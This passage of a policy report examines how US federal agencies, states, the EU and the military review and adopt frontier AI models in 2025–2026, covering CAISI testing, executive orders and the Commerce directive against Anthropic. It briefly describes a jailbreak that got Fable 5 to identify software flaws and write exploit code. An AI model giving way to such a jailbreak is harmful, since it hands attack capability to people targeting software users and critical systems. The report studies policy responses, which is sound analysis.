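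Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. They raised this in July, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) finds merit in that criticism and several others, including that the industry could stop the work itself instead of asking Washington to stop it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, replies that the signatories asked only for the tools to slow down later. He takes the letter as proof that many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are frightened of it.

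Amodei's proposals only partly fit the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic could afford mandatory tests and embedded evaluators more easily than a small competitor could. But he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the new law. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite. Anthropic could still lobby in private for something different from what its chief executive writes in an essay.

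In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to a coordinated slowdown even if Amodei is sincere, because the industry should not police itself and Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown would tend to preserve the existing order. Amodei himself counts it as an advantage that developers could gain time without giving up their commercial position.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose the company believes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. Leaving the race would then make a good outcome less likely, while slowing everyone down could make one more likely. But OpenAI could make the same calculation with the two percentages swapped, and then neither company would stop.

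## How governments decide whether a new model may be released

A government can make all the labs in its country wait at the same time, but it may hesitate because a rival country could move ahead. In the United States, this fear helped stop a presidential order on AI in May 2026. Three weeks later, the same government, worried about misuse, issued an order that took two of the strongest models off the market.

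### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities before release. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST.

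Labs often give CAISI a version of the model with few or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. CAISI can also continue testing after release.

The results are only advice. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no power to delay a launch. The office looks for dangers, but its tests also help the government understand how American AI compares with foreign AI. Officials could use that comparison as a reason to hurry.

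### The order that Trump postponed

After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, the White House worked on an executive order about reviewing such models. It considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call (2026). The draft instead invited labs to give national security agencies access to their strongest models up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support.

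On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign the order the next day. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He added that the order "could have been a blocker", according to The Washington Times (2026).

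*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly told Trump that people in the industry feared voluntary reviews would become a licensing system, slow American labs and give China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI reportedly spoke to Trump too. But one source said that Trump "just hates regulation", so China may have been more a justification than a cause. Trump's allies were divided. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to make testing mandatory.

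Frazier and Rozenshtein, who are legal scholars, accept that a 90-day review puts participating labs at a disadvantage, because they release their models later than labs that don't take part. They also doubt that CAISI has enough resources. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst, had pointed out that labs once released six models within three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models to test at any time if every review took 90 days, or two if every review took 30.

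They still thought these drawbacks were worth accepting. They warned that without a settled procedure, the government would improvise when a threat arrived and probably overreach. They published this on 26 May, 17 days before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic.

### What the signed order does

Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found only two notable changes from the draft. The revised order cut the review period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and gave the commerce secretary a formal role. The best models improve by about 14 index points a year on Epoch AI's trend, which is about 3.5 points in 90 days and just over one point in 30. A leading lab could easily lose its place over a 3.5-point difference.

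The final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviews. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a lab can ask whether an upcoming model qualifies, let the government test it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get early access to strengthen their defences.

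Much of the order concerns the government's own security. It directed agencies to start strengthening their networks within 30 days, and to set up a clearinghouse with the industry for finding and fixing software flaws.

The 30 days end when the lab gives the model to its trusted partners, not when it releases the model to the public. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for three weeks, the public would wait 51 days. A lab could also give the government only one day of access, or none.

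The order requires nothing of the labs, and it states that its section on releases does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still use its export powers against a model. It also gives nobody a right to sue if the government ignores its terms.

WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* calls the order a notable shift towards safety and security concerns for an administration that had preferred to leave AI companies alone. The law firm expects that some of the order's voluntary terms may appear in government contracts. A lab that ignored them might then lose business.

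Fast progress, in the form of Mythos, gave the White House a reason to issue the order. The industry's pace was also an argument for keeping reviews short. PBS suggested that a longer review period might have seemed "too burdensome for a fast-moving and highly competitive industry".

### The directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On Friday afternoon, a government letter ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg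 Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

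When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls at the end of the month, he referred instead to "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In export law, diversion is when a product reaches people or uses that the rules forbid.

The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the main export control law, passed in 2018, the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often done this by letter to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment when particular customers might be involved in such work. Export law also treats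 sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains how the order could cover Anthropic's foreign staff.

The directive was much broader than those letters because it covered every foreigner in the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Just Security also says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic, and notes speculation that this was connected to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

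Export controls are also a strange way to deal with a faulty safeguard. They did not formally stop Americans from using Fable 5, although an American criminal could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. The directive protected the public from misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to measures that included proactively looking for security risks and dealing with them, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

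Anthropic also agreed to more voluntary testing as a result of a binding order. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with the government's testers, computing power for tests, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks.

### How well the government reviewed its decision

The government had no published procedure for recalling a model, so the fairest standard is its own earlier practice. Before the launch, it worked with Anthropic for weeks to test Fable 5's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups also took part, and the testers spent thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The public record does not show whether anyone consulted CAISI's experts before sending the letter.

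The published evidence of danger is weak. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tried could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the flaws. If Anthropic is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere, even from China. Anthropic had already done a first comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the time it published its statement that Friday, so the government could probably have done a similar check quickly.

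Anthropic also had no proper chance to respond. The order took effect immediately, and the company says the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Officials had reason to act quickly if they believed that the jailbreak exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and any delay could have given attackers more time to use it. Unlike a cyberattack on a hospital, a suspension can be reversed. Officials may also have had secret evidence. Anthropic did find something to fix. Its new classifier, the program that screens requests, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

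But the order was broader than this concern required. It cut off American organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important systems. The government restored access for some of them two weeks later, before lifting the controls on Fable 5, and could have exempted them from the start.

The public evidence suggests that the directive was hasty. That judgement relies heavily on Anthropic's account and could change if the government published the letter and its evidence.

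Anthropic wants officials to have the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. But it objected to recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases, since no lab can yet prevent every jailbreak.

Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The criteria are how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, according to Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, but it is drafting this one with Amazon, which found the jailbreak.

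### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were unavailable, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

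OpenAI agreed and started a limited preview on 26 June. It said publicly that it was doing so at the government's request (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Sam Altman told staff that this was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, according to The Information. But he also wrote in a memo that it was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

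The strongest version, Sol, had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government therefore intervened at a level of danger below the one where OpenAI's rules are strictest.

CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the model's release, and OpenAI released it two days later. A White House official objected to that description, saying in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

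The official was right about the June order. But OpenAI received the request about two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic, a competitor, to withdraw its models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. It might have cooperated anyway, since Axios's source said it had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic.

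The preview lasted 13 days. Fortune reported that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch, so the request may not have delayed the launch much. The preview was a better review than the June directive because officials tested the model before most people had it, the developer could answer their questions, and no customers lost a product they already relied on. But the government still had no published standard that a model had to meet.

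### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline for finishing the framework for voluntary reviews. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Most of the public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended meetings about it or heard what happened there.

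Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, cites sources who said that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either term. A model under review would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. If those limits apply to the lab's own staff, a review could also delay the lab's internal use of the model, and therefore its work on the next one.

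Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers then examine roughly what the public will get, but they see the model late, when the lab has probably set a launch date and serious changes would be hard to make.

The framework leaves out open models, although a review before release would be especially useful for them because they can't be recalled once released. It could not have covered Chinese developers anyway, since it depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. American labs therefore face reviews that their Chinese competitors don't, which was one of the objections to the order in May.

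Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that companies that saw the final text were not allowed to scan or photograph it, so they rely largely on memory. Sources also told Axios that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the Hugging Face breach. The same day, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

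Governments have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since labs could otherwise train models to pass them. It is harder to justify hiding who decides, how long a review may last and what happens when a lab disagrees.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, relies mainly on the companies to check themselves. Microsoft was not one of the six, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI.

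The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board oversight, which appear to be the four layers. A lab's staff would monitor a model, an internal audit team would check their work, outside evaluators would check it independently, and the board would oversee the process.

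Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal duties. A lab that broke it could still release its model, though it might face bad publicity or lose favour with the White House.

Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The administration chose self-regulation, and on the same day Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. The accord does mention future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", and by the end of November he was proposing binding legislation.

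### State laws

States have passed binding laws more slowly. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties that three states impose on large developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
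| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a lab to get permission to release a model. California does not even have to approve a lab's report on a new model before the release.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might become just as dangerous. He wrote that "adaptability is critical", and saw fast progress as a reason to avoid fixed rules. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict law that relies mainly on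 disclosure and has a state agency recommend each year whether to update its definitions.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. She presented it as a common standard for leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Federal delay was thus a reason to regulate sooner, though the wish for consistent rules favored a weaker law.

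Illinois went further by requiring audits, but the audits begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If Epoch's trend continues, the best models will gain 21 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The wait gives auditors time to develop methods for a job that hardly exists yet, but it also means they will start with models quite unlike the ones lawmakers knew.

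Congress could still override some of these laws. A bipartisan draft from around the time of Trump's June order would create a federal system and temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). The administration had already moved against state rules with an executive order in December 2025, arguing that differing state rules would hold back American companies. Here the race with China is an argument for fewer rules, or at least a single set.

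### The European Union's timetable

Unlike the state laws, the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. The duties for developers of these models began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

Fast progress was one reason the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use, such as in hiring or border control, and had no separate rules for these models. Lawmakers were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the final law of 2024 included a chapter on them. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The Commission can change that threshold as technology develops.

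In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing another part of the law, the rules for high-risk uses, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the rules would apply by August 2028 at the latest. The Commission argued mainly that the technical standards companies need to follow the rules were not ready, and it also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. These concerns therefore influenced the proposal more than a belief that AI was moving too fast to regulate. But models will keep improving during the delay, so an employer could adopt several generations of hiring software before the rules for it apply.

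## How civilian agencies adopt new models

A civilian agency that wants to use a newly released model must buy it, check its security and work out how it could affect the people the agency serves. In the United States, most of the rules come from two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued in April 2025. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers buying AI, and *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers using it. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

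The White House (2025) justified the new rules on the grounds that government was falling behind. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said agencies had a "widening gap" in adopting AI, which he blamed mainly on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had already made adoption a priority.

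### From purchase to daily use

An agency first brings together staff who know about purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy and law. They list the likely risks and research the market. Before awarding a contract, the agency must test the products on offer as far as is practical. When it runs an independent evaluation, it must use its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see.

Before the system goes into use, an official must formally accept its security risk by granting an "authorization to operate". For cloud services, agencies can reuse a shared security review from FedRAMP, a programme run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. These reviews assess protection against intruders and data leaks, but not whether a model's answers are correct.

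That question matters most for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on things like people's rights, health, jobs or access to public services. Having a person make the final decision does not automatically take a system out of this category. For high-impact uses, M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects real use.
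2. Write an impact assessment, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI review it.
3. Monitor the AI once it is in use.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The Biden-era memorandum that M-25-21 replaced had set a deadline of December 2024 for similar safeguards, though it allowed extensions. The new rules were meant to speed up AI adoption, but they also gave agencies more time to put protections in place. Much else stayed the same, as the title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* suggests.

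Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People must be able to opt out where possible. OMB doesn't say how large or long a pilot may be, so an agency could keep a fairly large project under this exemption for some time.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but must find in writing that following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Fear of falling behind is not a listed reason. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew it every year. This power is awkward because the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

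### Which steps have become shorter

GSA has made buying AI much easier by negotiating nominal prices. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their products for $1 for a year. Google then offered its products for 47 cents per agency through 2026, and xAI for 42 cents for 18 months, to March 2027. These prices hardly affect an agency's budget, but it may face a large bill later. If 10,000 employees came to rely on a product with a hypothetical regular price of $30 a month each, keeping it would cost $3.6 million a year. Under M-25-22, agencies are supposed to protect themselves against dependence on one vendor. The deals can also end suddenly, as Anthropic's did in February 2026, when GSA cancelled it during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

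The security review has become faster too. FedRAMP authorisations used to take many months, often more than a year. In August 2025, GSA said it would prioritise widely used AI services under a newer scheme, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. These checks can shorten the review without weakening it if they cover the same risks.

Agencies can also avoid the impact assessment by deciding that a use is not high-impact. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that OPM was also exploring new AI tools for the government's main hiring websites. A tool that only supports an official's decision may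 not be the principal basis for that decision, but if it ranks a thousand applications and the official reads only the top fifty, the tool has in effect rejected the others.

Not every change has made adoption easier. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA introduced AI-specific contract terms on 19 October 2026, after making some changes that industry groups had requested.

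Models go out of date quickly, but this is a weaker reason for skipping steps than it seems. An agency that takes a year to buy a specific model will start with an outdated one, but it can avoid this by buying a subscription that lets the vendor swap in newer models. This creates a harder problem, because the agency may then be using a model it hasn't tested. OMB requires agencies to plan for reassessment after significant modifications, but it only encourages them to make vendors prove that a new version performs well enough before it replaces the old one.

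### How many uses there are

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the latest federal count as 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. But PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the 2024 total as 2,133, which would make the increase 69%. Asked whether agencies were using more AI or just reporting it better, Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA," referring to NASA's unusually large increase.

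Only about half of the uses on the list, 1,818, are in operation or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Many involve fairly ordinary work, such as summarising text, finding patterns in data and running chatbots. Executive Order 14434 nevertheless directs agencies to use a more ambitious term, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

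AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the total. Another 110 fell into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually. No government-wide count of waivers appears to be public, so it is hard to know how often agencies waive the safeguards.

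### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, launched an AI assistant called Elsa for all its staff on 2 June 2025. On 8 May its commissioner, Marty Makary, had announced that a first trial with scientific reviewers was complete and ordered every FDA centre to have AI by 30 June. Elsa launched four weeks before that deadline, and Makary said it was under budget. It could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code.

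FDA reviewers had tried Elsa's technology in the pilot, and one official said it did in minutes what used to take three days. The agency ran Elsa in a secure government cloud and said the models did not learn from companies' confidential submissions. But it published few details of the pilot, so outsiders could not tell how often the answers had been wrong.

Citing three FDA employees and internal documents, CNN reported in July that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real research. Staff also said that it lacked access to many of the documents they needed for reviews, though others found it useful for meeting notes and summaries. Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that nobody had to use Elsa. The agency's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up.

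Making the tool optional limits the harm only if staff have time to check its answers, and the FDA had just lost thousands of employees. In November 2026 it still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). No public evidence shows that an invented study affected a drug decision.

Belief in AI's abilities seems to have hurried this launch. When Makary set the deadline, he said that after years of conferences and panels "we cannot afford to keep talking". No law or outside event required the 30 June deadline. The staff cuts gave the agency another reason to want help quickly, although its leaders emphasised the technology. The pace later became less certain, which Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, attributes to turnover among the agency's leaders.

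### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. On 26 February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. VA had almost 90,000 contracts, or almost 3,000 for each day of the review. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, built a tool that used a language model to label VA contracts "munchable" if they seemed unnecessary. According to the news organisation ProPublica, he had no background in government or health care. Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025) reports that he said the deadline would have been impossible to meet without AI.

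Outside experts who examined the tool's code and instructions found that it relied on older, general-purpose models that did not suit the task, according to Coleman, one of ProPublica's reporters. They also found that it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, which would have made them worth $37 billion together. The model was given only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, a few pages of text, according to The Independent's *DOGE used flawed AI tool to ‘munch’ Veteran Affairs contracts, report claims*. Lavingia told ProPublica that "mistakes are always made."

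VA later cancelled some of the contracts that the tool had flagged, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for improving cancer treatment, but this does not show that the tool caused the cancellations. Particle.news' *VA Charts New AI Course After Error-Prone Contract-Review System Kills Essentials* reports that the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, far more than VA cancelled, and that VA staff reviewed its recommendations. In May 2025, Democrats in Congress complained that they were still waiting for accurate information about the department's process, according to *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025). The next month, two senators alleged that using AI had cut out meaningful input from VA's career experts, Government Executive (2025) reported.

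VA's inspector general examined the cancellations at the senators' request and reported in September 2026. On 21 February 2025, officials across many offices had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions (contracts or parts of contracts) and get them approved, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). VA had a questionnaire to identify contracts that veterans' care depended on, but the deadlines left too little time to use it properly. When some offices didn't finish, VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead.

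The 11-hour review happened five days before Trump's order. Lavingia built his tool to meet the deadline in that order, so it probably played no part in the review. Human reviewers were already rushing too much before they had the tool.

Staff who did finish often objected that contracts paid for vital operations, but VA leaders cut them anyway, according to records described in The Spokesman-Review. VA almost immediately paused its first plan, which covered about 870 contracts. On 5 March, VA (2025) announced a shorter list of 585, which it said followed a "thorough review" of nearly 2,000 contracts. It also said that ending those 585 would not harm veterans' care. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that officials still maintained in September 2026 that the cancellations had "no negative impact".

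The inspector general found that VA had generally followed the rules for ending contracts, according to *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026). VA terminated 435 contracts worth $1.1 billion. It had first reported $120.9 billion, according to *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026). Some of the wrong figures came from a faulty tracking dashboard and officials who did not know contracting terms. Bureaucracy Times does not mention the AI tool as a cause.

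The team moved quickly in this case because of political deadlines and cost-cutting. It used outdated models, an unlikely choice for a team eager to exploit rapid progress in AI. But confidence in AI still mattered, because it made an unrealistic deadline look achievable.

### Chat tools in VA hospitals

A second VA case is more closely tied to the policy of faster adoption. FedScoop, citing an inspector general's review published in June 2026, reports that VA gave clinical staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, without proper safeguards while following the administration's push to reduce oversight. The department had no formal way to identify, track or resolve generative AI risks, according to FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*. The inspector general warned of risks to patients, not of confirmed injuries.

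VA managed its pilot of another AI product, which drafts notes of medical appointments, more carefully than its chat tools (Bordoloi, 2026, *OIG Report Flags Patient Safety Risks in VA's Use of Generative AI*). This may be because a note-taking tool has one clear medical purpose that someone can assess in advance, while staff can start using a general chatbot for clinical questions without anyone deciding that they should.

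### The United Kingdom

The British government also wants to adopt AI quickly, and in its January 2025 action plan it told departments to "scan, pilot, scale". But faster approvals would not remove some of the obstacles that the National Audit Office has found. In a survey the office published in March 2024, 37% of 87 government bodies had deployed AI, usually for only one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning uses. A similar share said that a lack of skilled staff was holding them back.

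A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which follows up the auditors' work, also blamed old computer systems and poor data. It reported that about 28% of central government's systems were outdated, and that about half the digital and data jobs advertised in civil service campaigns in 2024 had gone unfilled. Departments had published only 33 records on the official register of algorithms by January 2025. Given the British evidence, bureaucracy probably doesn't explain most of the gap Barbaccia described, although American agencies may have more bureaucratic purchasing rules.

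British pilots also show why an agency might want to measure results before expanding. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial from the same period and found no good evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

### When slow adoption makes a service worse

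Delaying adoption can also harm the public. At the end of May 2022, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a backlog of 21.3 million unprocessed paper tax returns. Its employees were still typing in the numbers, although many state tax agencies had used scanning technology for years. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported that people who filed on paper typically waited more than six months for refunds, and many waited ten months or longer. A refund may be the largest payment a poor family receives all year.

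Scanning technology is much simpler than a frontier model, and it would not have prevented the whole backlog, since the pandemic had closed IRS offices and the agency was short of staff and money. But the delay in adopting it did harm, and no AI safety review caused that delay. OMB's current rules at least require agencies to consider such harm, because the impact assessment for a high-impact system must cover the potential effects of not using AI as well as those of using it.

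## How armed forces adopt new models

Unlike civilian agencies, the American armed forces follow orders on AI from the president and their own department. Since January 2026, those orders have put speed first. The Department of War (2026), still legally the Department of Defense, set out its approach in a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The memo applies to everything from office chatbots to software that helps plan attacks.

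### The January 2026 memo

Hegseth sees "unprecedented velocity" in frontier models and concludes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He also expects military AI to remain a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He orders the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs many of the department's AI programmes, to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He makes this a "primary procurement criterion", so a lab that delivers slowly could lose contracts.

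Rapid progress is a better reason to avoid long delays in adopting models than to set a 30-day limit. A department that already updates within 60 days gains only about one point on Epoch AI's index by cutting the delay to 30. Rapid progress also makes skipping a model less harmful, because a better one will soon follow.

The memo requires CDAO to track "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for seven leading projects and report on them monthly. It defines neither term, but the first is presumably how soon a tool reaches its users, and the second how long a team takes to gather feedback and deliver an improved version. CDAO must also measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and future funding depends mainly on those results. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face budget reviews.

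None of these measures counts mistakes directly. A project manager can cite a measure that improves with an early launch, but none that records a fault testers caught by taking another two weeks.

A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. The memo lists security approvals, testing, certification and contracting among the possible obstacles. The board cannot waive Congress's requirements, such as independent operational tests before full production of a major weapon, but it could set aside many of the detailed rules on testing and security, which are department policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for setting up the board and receives the monthly reports on speed. The department does not appear to have published a list of the board's waivers.

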